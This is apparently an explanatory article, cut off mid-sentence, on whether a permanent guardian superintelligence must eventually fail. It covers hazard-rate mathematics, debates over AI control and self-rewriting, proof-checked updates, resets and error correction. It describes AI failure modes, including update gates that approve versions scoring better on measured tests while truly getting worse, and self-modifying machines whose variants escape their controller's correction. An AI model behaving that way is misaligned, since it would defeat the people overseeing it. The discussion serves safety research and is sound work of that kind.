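# The cumulative failure probability of a permanent guardian superintelligence

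## The arithmetic of surviving forever

A guardian superintelligence is a hypothetical AI, far more capable than people, whose permanent task is to prevent existential catastrophes. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as through a war that nobody survives or a tyranny that never ends. Some writers hope that an AI with the right goals could protect humanity from every such risk for the rest of the future, which could last millions or billions of years. Over that much time, even a small constant chance of failure per century makes eventual failure nearly certain. Much of the disagreement about permanent guardians is over whether the chance of failure has to stay constant, and if not, how fast it could fall.

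### What a guardian would do, and how it could fail

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. A world government could be one, democratic or not, and so could a friendly superintelligent machine too strong for anyone else to thwart. Bostrom imagined that such a machine might be almost invisible in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. He thought that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop internal challengers from emerging. He also saw the main drawback, which is that "[a]ll the eggs are in one basket." When one state goes bad, its neighbours can overtake it, invade it or take in its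 emigrants, but a singleton has no neighbours. The definition assumes much of what a sceptic would want shown, since an agency that can prevent any threat to itself has a failure rate of zero from threats.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed an AI Nanny somewhat smarter than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large robot workforce. Its built-in goals would include blocking technologies that threatened its mission, and it would have strong inhibitions against rewriting those goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. It would also have a mandate to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny's job is temporary. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* allows for a permanent version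 that holds off the Singularity (a runaway burst of progress driven by superhuman AI) "eternally".

A guardian with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing per century has a total failure risk of about 0.2% over the 200 years before a handover on Goertzel's schedule. If the failure rate stays the same and there is no handover, the guardian is certain to fail eventually.

Guardian failure means that the guardian is destroyed, stops protecting people, or turns against them, and does not recover. A fault that the guardian repairs does not count, however much damage it does. Guardian failure becomes an existential catastrophe only if people cannot cope without the guardian.

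The builders might get the guardian's goals wrong and not notice before they switch it on. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a short working paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls this kind of one-off risk a transition risk, and distinguishes it from a state risk, which continues for as long as a situation lasts. If there is a 10% chance that the guardian's goals are wrong from the start, that is serious, but it multiplies the chance of survival by 0.9 only once and never compounds, so the problem of permanence is about state risk.

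### Hazard rates and survival

Take the century as the unit of time. The hazard rate r(n) is the chance that the guardian fails in century n, given that it has lasted until then. To get through N centuries it has to get through each of them in turn, so its survival probability is

S(N) = (1 − r(1)) × (1 − r(2)) × … × (1 − r(N)).

Because each r(n) is conditional on the guardian having lasted until then, the product is exact whether or not the centuries are independent. For example, if a narrow escape in one century makes the guardian more careful in the next, the formula accounts for this through a lower r(n) for the next century.

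The cumulative hazard H(N) is the sum r(1) + r(2) + … + r(N). It can exceed 1, so it is not a probability, but when it is small it closely approximates the probability of having failed. For example, two centuries with a 1% risk each have a cumulative hazard of 2% and a failure probability of 1.99%.

Time can also run continuously. Let h(t) be the hazard rate at time t, so that a guardian still working at t fails in the next short interval dt with probability h(t)dt. Then S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − h(t)dt). In other words S falls at the rate h(t)S(t), and starting from S(0) = 1 the solution is

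S(t) = e^(−H(t)), where H(t) is the integral of h from 0 to t.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this set-up for civilisation as a whole in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economics paper on whether faster technological progress makes catastrophe more or less likely. The algebra is the same for a guardian.

If a guardian has a constant probability r of failing each century, its chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N, which approaches zero as N grows for any r above zero. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per century, the guardian has an even chance of lasting about 69,000 years. Its chance of lasting a million years, or 10,000 centuries, is 0.999^10,000, which is roughly 0.005%. Cutting the failure rate to 1 in a million per century raises its chance of lasting a million years to 99%, but its chance of lasting a billion years is only about 0.005%. As long as the rate stays constant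 over time, making it a thousand times lower makes the guardian's expected survival time a thousand times longer, but the guardian still eventually fails.

*Survivorship curves and existential risk* notes that under a constant hazard the expected remaining lifetime never changes. A guardian that has worked for a million years would therefore have, on average, as long left as it had on its first day. Biological species seem to behave roughly like this. The paper cites evidence that extinction rates stay about constant within families of species, though it also cites one study of foraminifera (single-celled marine organisms) in which the rate rises with age, from 0.08 per million years for a species one million years old to 0.17 at forty million.

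### How fast the rate has to fall

If no single century is certain to be fatal, the chance of surviving forever is positive exactly when the sum of the hazard rates converges, meaning that the running total H(N) stays below some finite number however large N becomes. The proof needs two inequalities.

For any x, 1 − x is never larger than e^(−x). Applying this to each century and multiplying gives S(N) ≤ e^(−H(N)), where S(N) is the probability of surviving N centuries and H(N) is the cumulative hazard over them. If H(N) grows without limit, e^(−H(N)) goes to zero, and so does the survival probability.

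For the other direction, suppose that the sum of the r(n) converges. Since (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab, which is at least 1 − a − b, repeating the step shows that a product of factors 1 − r(n) is at least 1 minus the sum of those r(n). Because the sum converges, the rates after some century M add up to less than one half, so a guardian that survives through century M has a better than even chance of surviving everything that follows. Its chance of surviving through M is also positive, because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. The chance of lasting forever is the product of these two chances, so it is above zero.

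If the total hazard over all time, H, is below 1, the same inequalities put the chance of lasting forever between 1 − H and e^(−H).

So the failure rate must not only approach zero but approach it quickly. The table shows how quickly by comparing guardians that each have a 1% chance of failing in their first century.

| Hazard rate in century n | Sum over all centuries | Lasts 1 million years | Lasts 1 billion years | Lasts forever |
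|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | infinite | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1% divided by √n | infinite | 14% | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0 |
| 1% divided by n | infinite | 91% | 85% | 0 |
| 1% divided by n² | 1.64% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 1%, halving each century | 2% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

If the risk of failure starts at 1% and halves each period, the risks add up to 2% (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on), so the probability of surviving forever is about 98%.

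The 1/n decline is the borderline case. Its sum diverges, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, as is the sum of the next four terms, the next eight, and so on without end. But the total grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of centuries. The guardian in the table has an 85% chance of still operating after a billion years, and that chance does not fall to 50% until about 7 × 10³¹ years have passed, although its chance of lasting forever is zero. Anyone who needs a guardian for only a finite period, however long, can therefore tolerate hazard rates that the convergence condition rules out.

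Dividing the first century's rate by n² in century n gives a total of π²/6, or about 1.64, times that rate. This is slightly lower than the total from halving the rate every century, which is twice the first century's rate. Halving reduces the rate far faster in the long run, but in the second century the n² rate is 0.25% and the halving rate is 0.5%. The early difference matters more because nearly all of the risk in both cases comes in the first several centuries.

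If the failure rate in century n falls as n to the power of minus p, the sum of the rates converges only if p exceeds 1. This follows from comparing the sum with the integral of x to the power of minus p from 1 to N. For p = 1 the integral is the logarithm of N, which grows without limit, and for p below 1 it grows faster still. For p above 1 it never exceeds 1/(p − 1), so the rates add up to at most (1 + 1/(p − 1)) times the first century's rate. The total grows as p approaches 1 but is finite for any p above 1. With p = 1.1 and a first-century rate of 1%, the rates add up to 10.6%, and the guardian has about a 90% chance of lasting forever.

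If the guardian's risk of failure per century declines as 1/n, it faces the same risk each time its age doubles. Its chance of failing is about 0.7% between centuries 1,000 and 2,000, and again between centuries 1,000,000 and 2,000,000. For the guardian to have a chance of lasting forever, its risk per doubling must shrink fast enough for those risks to have a finite sum.

In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety measures divide the hazard rate by (1 + t)², which would be enough by itself to make survival possible, but advancing technology multiplies the rate by (1 + t)ᵏ. If k is below 1, cumulative hazard stays finite and survival is still possible. If k is 1.5, the hazard rate keeps falling forever, yet the chance of surviving forever is zero. They conclude that catastrophe is avoidable only if, roughly, the world is "on track eventually to grow ever safer". A guardian that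 merely froze the world in its present state would not meet that standard, because any constant positive hazard rate makes eventual catastrophe certain.

### The nuclear debate

The claim that small risks add up to certainty became widely known through warnings about nuclear war. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2023) writes in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* that the English novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty", and that many people believed the exaggeration would be justified if a war occurred within a century. The anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott used the same phrase in 1984.

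A year later the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, an inventor of public-key cryptography, offered a proof in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War*. He described the world as in one of two states, armed defence or global war. Before 1945 it could move in both directions, and it had twice entered global war and come back. He argued that nuclear weapons made global war an absorbing state, one that a system can enter but never leave. If each year brings some chance of entering it, the world ends up there sooner or later. He compared this with playing Russian roulette repeatedly. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of being dead is 16.7% after one pull of the trigger, 66.5% after six and 97.4% after twenty. Adding chambers slows the rise, but the chance still approaches 100% as the pulls continue.

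This is right for a constant probability. But Hellman also wrote that it does not matter "whether the probability varies with time", as long as it stays above zero, and his proof does not support this. The conclusion requires the probabilities over time to add up to infinity. A fixed minimum above zero would guarantee that, but merely staying above zero does not.

The physicist Richard Garwin, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, gave the counterexample the same year in *Is There A Way Out?* (1985), a panel discussion on nuclear strategy published in Harper's. Suppose that the probability of nuclear war this year is 1%, and that each year people cut it to 80% of what it was the year before. Then, Garwin said, the cumulative probability for all time is 5%. The yearly probabilities add up to 1% divided by 0.2, or 5%. This sum is the cumulative hazard, and the exact probability of war is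 slightly lower, at 4.9%. War is therefore very unlikely ever to happen, even though the yearly risk never reaches zero.

Garwin's example shows that inevitability does not follow from the mathematics, but it is a demanding forecast. About 96% of the total risk falls in the first fifteen years, and the yearly probability of nuclear war would have to keep falling after that, to about one in a million by 2026, forty-one years on. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the risk had instead risen. By his account, the world had been pulling the trigger once every fifteen years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and was pulling it once a year during the war.

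Robert Johansen of the World Policy Institute, another member of Garwin's panel, gave a reason why the yearly risk might have a floor. He argued in Harper's that deterrence must keep some probability of failing in the long run, because otherwise it would cease to deter. If he was right, the annual cuts to 80% must eventually stop, and the roulette argument applies from then on. Garwin's sum is correct, but one can dispute whether anything in the world will keep producing the cuts.

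Nye objects to the inevitability argument on different grounds. Coin flips are independent, he says, while human affairs are more like loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds on the next. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened leaders, which made war less likely in 1963. The history is persuasive, but dependence between years does not defeat the argument, because the product formula never assumed independence. The Cuban example shows that the hazard rate can fall after a scare, but long-run survival would require it to keep falling, and fast enough. Nye also repeats, without correcting it, the abolitionists' complaint that even halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero. That is true, but it does not rule out surviving forever, because risks that halve every year add up to a finite total. He also repeats the claim that a 1% risk per forty years becomes 99% after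 eight thousand years, which is too high. The formula gives 87%, and reaching 99% takes about eighteen thousand years.

Much of the argument about nuclear war did not depend on an infinite time horizon. In *Nuclear War*, Hellman listed everyday ways a war could start, including regional conflicts, stray missiles, drunk or drugged custodians, and computer faults. The United States alone had 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980. He concluded that such chances, each small on any one day, make war "virtually inevitable" over a century. That claim is about the size of the hazard rate, so evidence about accidents and crises can support or undermine it. No such record exists for a claim about forever, which depends on how the rate behaves in the distant future.

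Hellman addressed this by adding a third state to his diagram, a "world beyond war", which would also be absorbing, so a world that reached it could no longer fall into global war. A permanent guardian is likewise meant to move humanity from a dangerous state into one that cannot lead to catastrophe. If the guardian can fail, that state is not absorbing, and the same calculation has to be repeated with the guardian's own hazard rates.

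### Existential security

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the goal its current name, existential security, in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines it as a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Ord considers zero risk impossible and instead asks humanity to treat risk as a non-renewable budget for its whole future, which each generation should use sparingly. He uses the same arithmetic as Garwin. At a steady 1% risk per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has existed so far. If the rate instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81%, the risks would add up to 10%, and the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be a little over 90%.

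Two routes lead to existential security. In the first, the risk keeps falling, quickly enough for the sum to converge. The rate may rise now and then, provided that the total stays small. Ord stresses this route, which depends on some reason for the risk to fall. For example, according to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will soon drop to a permanently low level.

The other route is an extremely low, steady risk. Nothing can survive a constant risk forever, so this works only if the future has an end, perhaps when the last stars burn out. If that end were a trillion years away, a risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year would add up to about 1% over the whole period. That is a failure rate of one in a trillion per century, a billion times lower than the 0.1% per century at which a guardian would almost certainly fail within a million years.

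## The view that a permanent guardian must eventually fail

Some researchers doubt that a guardian's failure rate could keep falling, because the guardian would have to keep changing. Over a million years, its parts would wear out many times, and it would face threats its builders did not foresee. It would have to learn, repair itself and probably rewrite its own code, and any of those changes could disable it or turn it against people.

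### The perpetual safety machine

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Roman Yampolskiy Discusses*, he put the chances of success "close to zero". He told Fridman that developers might make the next few models safe, but the models will go on learning, modifying themselves and dealing with malicious people. Someone whose account is hacked can change the password, he argued, but nobody gets a second chance after an existential catastrophe. He said the builders would therefore need to write the most complex software ever without bugs on the first try, and it would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more. The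 essay *Designing for perpetual control* develops the comparison and quotes him saying in 2024 that perpetual safety means guaranteeing that every "new iteration is just as safe".

The argument comes to this:

1. A superintelligence keeps rewriting itself for as long as it runs.
2. No method can guarantee that a new version is as safe as the one before.
3. One unsafe version can cause a catastrophe with no recovery.
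4. Therefore, given enough versions, the catastrophe happens.

Whether a permanent guardian must eventually fail depends on what the missing guarantee means. If each version has at least some fixed chance of being unsafe, even one in a trillion, the guardian must eventually fail. If the chance is always above zero but has no fixed minimum, eventual failure follows only if the chances across all versions add up to infinity. The comparison with perpetual motion gives no reason to believe in a fixed minimum.

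The argument draws attention to the number of rewrites, which may matter more than the number of centuries. A guardian that rewrote itself daily for a billion years would do so about 365 billion times. To keep the total risk near 1%, the average rewrite could have no more than about a 1 in 37 trillion chance of going fatally wrong. If the guardian rewrote itself once a century, a chance of 1 in a billion would be low enough. Yampolskiy's demand for zero bugs is stricter than necessary, because a guardian can find and repair a bug without failing.

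Physicists can dismiss a perpetual motion machine without inspecting it because the conservation of energy rules out every design. Nobody has found a comparable law about safety. Unlike an ideal perpetual motion machine, a guardian can also use energy from outside to repair itself.

In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2020) observed that nobody had published a proof that the control problem is solvable, though computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in it. He concluded that people can hope for safer AI but never for AI that is 100% safe, and that anything less is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. Even if 100% safety is out of reach, it is mathematically possible for a guardian to have a 98% chance of lasting forever. Whether that is enough depends on the risks humanity would face without a guardian.

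Yampolskiy also quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment. Yudkowsky wrote that calling friendly AI impossible makes a claim about every mind that anyone could design, and that a single counterexample would refute it.

The closest result to a general law comes from the theory of computation. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) studied an automatic gate that must accept or reject each proposed new version of a program. They proved that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof constructs a candidate program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Letting the gate make random choices does not avoid this problem.

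But a guardian's gate does not have to accept every improvement. A gate that rejects every update never lets a bad one through. The theorem therefore shows that avoiding all bad updates means rejecting some good ones, and it does not set a minimum probability of failure.

Another result from Moser and colleagues should worry a guardian's builders more. If the gate considers a limited number of candidates and tests each for a limited time, it can reliably pick updates that raise the measured score. But the researchers constructed a chain of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. A guardian could therefore get steadily worse over a million approved updates without failing a test. The construction shows that such chains exist, but not how often a real system would follow one.

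### Evolution inside the machine

Remmelt Ellen, who wants research money to go into stopping the development of general AI, makes a more physical argument, which draws on the work of his mentor Forrest Landry. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* is a long statement of it. It concerns AI that can maintain itself without people, including the mines, factories and power stations that it would need. As premises and conclusion:

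1. Such a machine must keep learning and replacing worn-out parts, so new variants of its code and hardware keep appearing.
2. Variants that happen to get themselves maintained and copied spread, whether or not anyone intended their effects.
3. A controller can track and correct only a small part of what the machine does to the world, so the variants that spread are those whose effects escape correction.
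4. The conditions that suit machines mostly kill people. Melting silicon for chips, for example, takes temperatures of about 1,400 °C.
5. Therefore the machine eventually makes the world unliveable for people.

The argument depends mainly on the premise about the controller, which is that adequate control is impossible in principle. Ellen divides control into five steps: detecting what is happening, modelling it, simulating what will follow, comparing the result with the intended values, and correcting the difference. Each step misses something, and he argues that the gaps compound. Correction also removes only the detectable harmful variants, leaving the others to spread.

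If Ellen is right, the failure rate rises over time, so the question of whether the risks add up to a finite total does not arise. His argument also does not depend on an endless future, because he expects extinction within hundreds of years at most. He would accept a guaranteed low ceiling on the risk over about 500 years. A ceiling of 1% over that period would allow a risk of about 0.2% per century.

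The argument is weakest where it moves from incomplete control to inadequate control. A thermostat can keep a room warm while tracking almost nothing about the air in it. Ellen accepts that the question is whether the possible control exceeds the necessary control, but he estimates neither and leaves calculating the rates to others. He supports his timescale with a thousand-year exponential trend in energy use, which, if it continued, would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. That would doom any civilisation whose energy use kept growing, but a guardian tasked with protecting people could stop the growth.

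One reader of Ellen's essays asked how a single machine could evolve, since selection needs a population. Ellen answered that even a singleton consists of many parts that store different code and wear out at different times, so it counts as a population for this purpose. Another reader granted that a very large system would drift this way given enough time, but expected superintelligent AIs to limit errors so well that nobody could measure the effect before the Sun dies. Both Ellen and this reader are relying on intuition about how fast the drift would happen.

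A third reader pointed out that humanity is also a perpetual learning machine, so the same logic applies to it. If every learning system eventually drifts into destroying itself, having a guardian may be no worse than having none. Ellen's claim that machines and people need different conditions is meant to answer this objection, because a human society that drifts is still made of people who need air, water and mild temperatures.

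Ellen also argues that control leads to an infinite regress, because a controller able to keep up with the machine would have to be a learning machine too, and would need its own controller. David Eubanks described a simpler version in a blog post, *surviving entropy* (2010). He imagined sending a satellite a program over a noisy radio link and having the program find and fix its own transmission errors. The program cannot be certain to succeed, because the errors may have damaged the part that does the fixing.

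Eubanks's answer was to send several copies, split into segments that check one another. If a program has 28 symbols, each with a 95% chance of arriving intact, and the sender transmits five copies, the chance that at least one whole copy arrives intact is 74%. If the sender splits each copy into four segments, the satellite needs only one intact version of each segment, and the chance rises to 99%, provided that the checks work. Mutual checking can end the regress, although the checkers can still share a fault.

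In another online exchange with Ellen, a critic argued that an aligned AI could design a successor with enough error-correcting code to stay essentially uncorrupted until the heat death of the universe. As a singleton, the successor would decide what happened on Earth and leave nothing to selection. Ellen replied that this overestimated what error correction can do. A computer can restore a flipped bit by comparing it with a stored copy, but there is no stored copy to show how a network that has just learned something new should act in a situation nobody has met before.

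Ellen is right about the limits of the codes. His critic can still argue that if the codes keep the guardian's goals intact, the remaining errors are errors of judgement, which a guardian with good goals would want to find and fix. Ellen and his critic disagree about whether the guardian would catch enough of these errors, and neither gave a numerical estimate.

### Proving each rewrite safe

Yudkowsky (2006) proposed a way to keep an AI from accumulating errors as it modifies its own code. Engineers who cannot patch a chip after they ship it sometimes prove its design correct, with people guiding the proof and a machine checking every step. A long proof checked this way is as reliable as a short one. An AI could require a similar proof before each change.

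Requiring a proof for each rewrite would change how the risk accumulates. If each of a million rewrites has its own independent chance of going wrong, the total risk grows with each one. If every rewrite comes with a valid proof, the remaining doubt is mostly about the proof checker and the assumptions, which all the rewrites share. A 1% chance that the assumptions were wrong from the start adds about 1% to the guardian's total risk, however many rewrites follow. But assumptions about the physical world can also become false later, and Ellen's argument is largely about effects that no such assumptions would capture.

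Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, compared proofs with statistical filters. For a system that proposes one change after another, Scrivens required the chances of accepting an unsafe change to have a finite sum, as in the condition for surviving forever, and the chances of accepting a safe change to have an infinite sum, so that the system never stops improving.

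Suppose a filter judges changes by their features, as a spam filter judges email. If safe and unsafe changes look partly alike, and the filter's false-acceptance rate falls as a power of the number of changes, then making it strict enough to keep the total risk finite also makes it reject nearly all the safe changes. In one worked example with a million proposed changes, the best possible filter whose false-acceptance rates add up to 1 accepts about 87 safe changes. A gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe accepts about 500,000, with a false-acceptance rate of zero.

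A filter might still satisfy both conditions if its false-acceptance rate fell just fast enough to have a finite sum, but it would accept improvements very slowly. Scrivens also tested a proof-based gate on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The gate accepted 35% of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided an estimate of the model's sensitivity to changes was correct. A guardian might not need endless improvement, so a filter that eventually rejected every change could still be adequate, as long as no threat outgrew the guardian.

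Later work on self-trusting reasoners found a difficulty in the proof-based plan. Suppose a guardian will accept a successor only if it can prove the successor safe, and the successor will act only on what it can prove safe from the same axioms. To approve the successor in general, the guardian must prove that whatever those axioms prove safe really is safe. The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that such a system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. So the guardian cannot give general approval to a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It can approve one with weaker axioms, but that successor can approve only a still weaker one, and in the simplest version of the scheme the chain ends after finitely many rewrites. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013 and found partial ways around it.

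The obstacle limits what a guardian can prove about its successor but does not make the successor dangerous. A guardian could also avoid much of the problem by never rewriting its proof checker, since people would then need to trust the checker only once.

### A fixed core, or a return to a tested state

One of Ellen's readers proposed a design like this, in which an unchangeable controller, protected by redundant copies, directs other systems that are free to learn and adapt. Ellen's essay contains a partial reply, which is that constraints reliable enough to trust would also stop the machine from adapting to a complicated world. The controller would need to learn if it had to recognise every new threat, but it might not if it only enforced a few rules.

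*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a small example from today's software, a program for running AI agents in which a machine checks certain safety rules before each release. The core rules on what the agents may do held through six releases, while the developers added rules for memory, self-improvement and other functions. The check covers a simplified model of the program, and six releases are very few compared with the millions that a permanent guardian might need.

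The reader who proposed the unchangeable controller also suggested that an aligned AI might schedule its own destruction and leave people a way to start a fresh version, if that was less risky than running one evolving version forever. Goertzel's AI Nanny is similar in that it has a 200-year limit, but it would hand over to a different AI.

Resets help most when the danger comes from changes that accumulate. Suppose a guardian's hazard rate is zero after a reset and then climbs by one percentage point per century. Without further resets, it has an even chance of failing within about 1,200 years. If it returns to its tested state every year, its hazard rate averages 0.005% per century, and it has an even chance of lasting 1.4 million years.

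Resetting the guardian at regular intervals helps enormously, but it makes the hazard constant on average, so the guardian still fails eventually. To have any chance of lasting forever, it would have to reset more and more often, and the resets would have to become safer fast enough for their risks to have a finite sum.

A reset also erases what the guardian has learned since the last one, including about new threats. If people let it keep that knowledge, the fault may remain too. A reset does not undo what the guardian has already done to the world. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, a 2026 paper on agents that revise their own supporting software, notes that rollback covers "only effects within its recovery model" and recommends physical or spending limits on consequential actions.

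Returning to an earlier state does not restart the risk calculation. *SGM* (2025) describes a self-modifying system that replaces proofs with statistical tests and gives them a single error budget for its lifetime. If the system resets that budget, the lifetime guarantee no longer holds without a separate argument.

### Being many or being smart

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, asked what anything, whether a species, a civilisation or the data on a hard drive, would need to survive forever. He reached the same condition as before, that the yearly chance of survival must rise towards 1 quickly enough, and described two ways to meet it. One is to make many varied copies that live in different places, as living things do. The other is to be smart enough to predict and avoid dangers. A singleton has to rely mainly on being smart, even if it runs on many computers.

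He illustrated the difference with a game in which a player must decide each turn whether to act. Suppose acting is safe on every odd-numbered turn before turn 999, but fatal on turn 999 and every later odd multiple of 999. If some members of a large population happen not to act on turn 999, the population loses the rest and recovers. A single player that has learned to act on odd-numbered turns dies unless it has worked out a deeper rule in time. It has to keep improving its understanding of the world without ever being able to learn from a fatal mistake.

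The single player is also part of the world it must predict. Eubanks imagines a robot with a Rule Zero that forbids self-destruction. The robot may need to rewrite its rules to cope with new conditions, so it must check that no series of rewrites will ever lead it to drop Rule Zero. To do that, it would have to simulate every future version of itself in every situation. Turing's result on the halting problem implies that no general method can settle such questions for all programs.

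Eubanks then proposes a "complexity tax". He would multiply the robot's chance of survival by 1 − Ω, where Ω is the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops, a number that no algorithm can compute. This step does not work, because a guardian would not be a random program and the value of Ω depends on the programming language, which can hardly affect a robot's odds. People can also prove things about particular programs despite the halting problem, as Eubanks acknowledges. Even if the tax were valid, it would apply only once and leave a positive chance of lasting forever, so *Survival Strategies* does not support the claim that a guardian must fail. Eubanks concludes that both strategies can work and that being many is more robust.

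He supports keeping copies with a calculation. Suppose a hard drive has a 50% chance of surviving each year. The owner starts with one drive, adds another every year, and replaces any that fail with copies of the survivors. If the drives fail independently, the data has a 28.9% chance of lasting forever, the same as the chance of one drive lasting 1.79 years. But if something also has a constant yearly chance, however small, of destroying all the drives at once, the data's chance of lasting forever falls to zero.

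## The view that copying and error correction can make the failure rate fall fast enough

The data on Eubanks's hard drives has a chance of lasting forever because the owner keeps adding drives and the drives fail independently. Some researchers think the same method could preserve an AI's memory, calculations and goals.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the most detailed case in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursues a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. One of their example goals is enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction, which would be part of a guardian's job. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, and warn that it could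 preserve bad goals as well as good ones.

The argument has three parts. The institution could store its goal without losing any information, if necessary as a complete digital mind that it could consult. The AIs that work for it could stay loyal to that goal. And if it began with uncontested economic and military power, it could survive disasters and opponents. Finnveden and colleagues think the parts about storage and survival "seem solid". They are less sure about loyalty, because they "don't have arguments that knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift".

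They are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, since an institution could last that long even if it stopped all change. Leaving aside alien civilizations, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they give this at least a 20% chance of being feasible. They name three things that could still end such an institution: aliens, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, and a physical event that disrupts the whole universe.

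### Voting and repair

The simplest form of error correction is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, a majority of five about 0.001%, and a majority of nine about once in 80 million. Each extra pair of copies divides the chance of error by about thirty, so it falls exponentially with the number of copies. This works only if each copy is right more than half the time.

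The copies also need regular repair. The computer scientist Gács (1986) wrote that information stored in a machine with unreliable parts decays and "must be actively maintained". Suppose each stored bit has a 1 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day. Over a billion years it would flip between three and four times on average, so five unrepaired copies would end up as noise. If the machine resets all five to the majority value every day, it can keep a petabyte (8 million billion bits) for a billion years with about a 0.003% chance of a single error. With only three copies, about 900,000 bits would go wrong.

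Voting inside one computer does not help if a meteorite hits it. Finnveden and colleagues therefore want the institution to spread its data, its AI systems and the resources for rebuilding across the Earth, and to replace whatever a local disaster destroys. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy everything.

They consider few natural disasters large enough. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people worldwide mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops. An institution run by AIs could survive the dark years on nuclear power or stored energy. A large enough asteroid could melt the Earth's surface, but even the one that killed the dinosaurs was much too small for that. The ageing Sun will kill all complex life on Earth in one to two billion years, which leaves ample time to move copies to other solar systems.

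### Shannon's theorem

Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that far less redundancy than five full copies can be enough. Storing data is like sending a message to the future through a channel that sometimes garbles it. Each channel has a capacity, the amount of information that each transmitted bit can reliably carry. Shannon's noisy-channel theorem shows that a sender who stays below the capacity can use codes that make the chance of error as small as anyone wants, provided that the message is long enough.

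If a channel flips each bit independently with probability p, its capacity is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

When the channel flips 1% of bits, its capacity is 0.92, so the sender needs to transmit about 1.09 bits for each bit of the message. When it flips 10%, the sender needs about 1.9. At 50%, the capacity is zero and no code works.

Simple repetition requires more copies for each further cut in the error rate, whereas Shannon's codes can be made more reliable by encoding longer blocks, with the same overhead. The theorem does not provide a way to construct these codes, but according to Finnveden and colleagues, the best ones in use today come close to the theoretical limit. To store data for a long time, a machine also has to decode and re-encode it regularly, before it accumulates more errors than the code can correct.

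### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Shannon's theorem assumes that the encoder and decoder make no mistakes, but a guardian would have to build them from the same kind of fallible parts as its memory. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) considered machines in which every part sometimes fails, including the parts that check the others.

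His first method was to run three copies of a machine and take a majority vote. Suppose that each machine's output is wrong with probability η, and that the voter itself errs with probability ε. At least two of the three outputs are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The final answer is wrong if the voter works but the majority is wrong, or if the majority is right but the voter errs. The new error probability is therefore

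η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the machine repeats this at every stage and ε is below 1/6, the error settles slightly above ε. For example, voters that err 8% of the time give a final error of about 10%. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error drifts towards 50%, where the output gives no information about the right answer. Von Neumann could not give every part of a real network such favourable inputs, so his full construction needed an error rate below 0.73%.

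With this method, the answer is never more reliable than the last voter, and every step in the calculation triples the hardware. A calculation 160 steps long would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many parts, a factor von Neumann estimated to be somewhat larger than the number of electrons in the universe.

His second method, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires and never reduces the answer to a single wire. A bundle counts as a yes if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and as a no if at most 7% do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, a restoring stage pushes a nearly unanimous bundle closer to unanimity. The method works if each basic part errs less than 1.07% of the time. For parts that err 0.5% of the time, von Neumann estimated the probability that an operation fails at 2.7% with bundles of 1,000 wires, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 10,000 and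 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ with 20,000.

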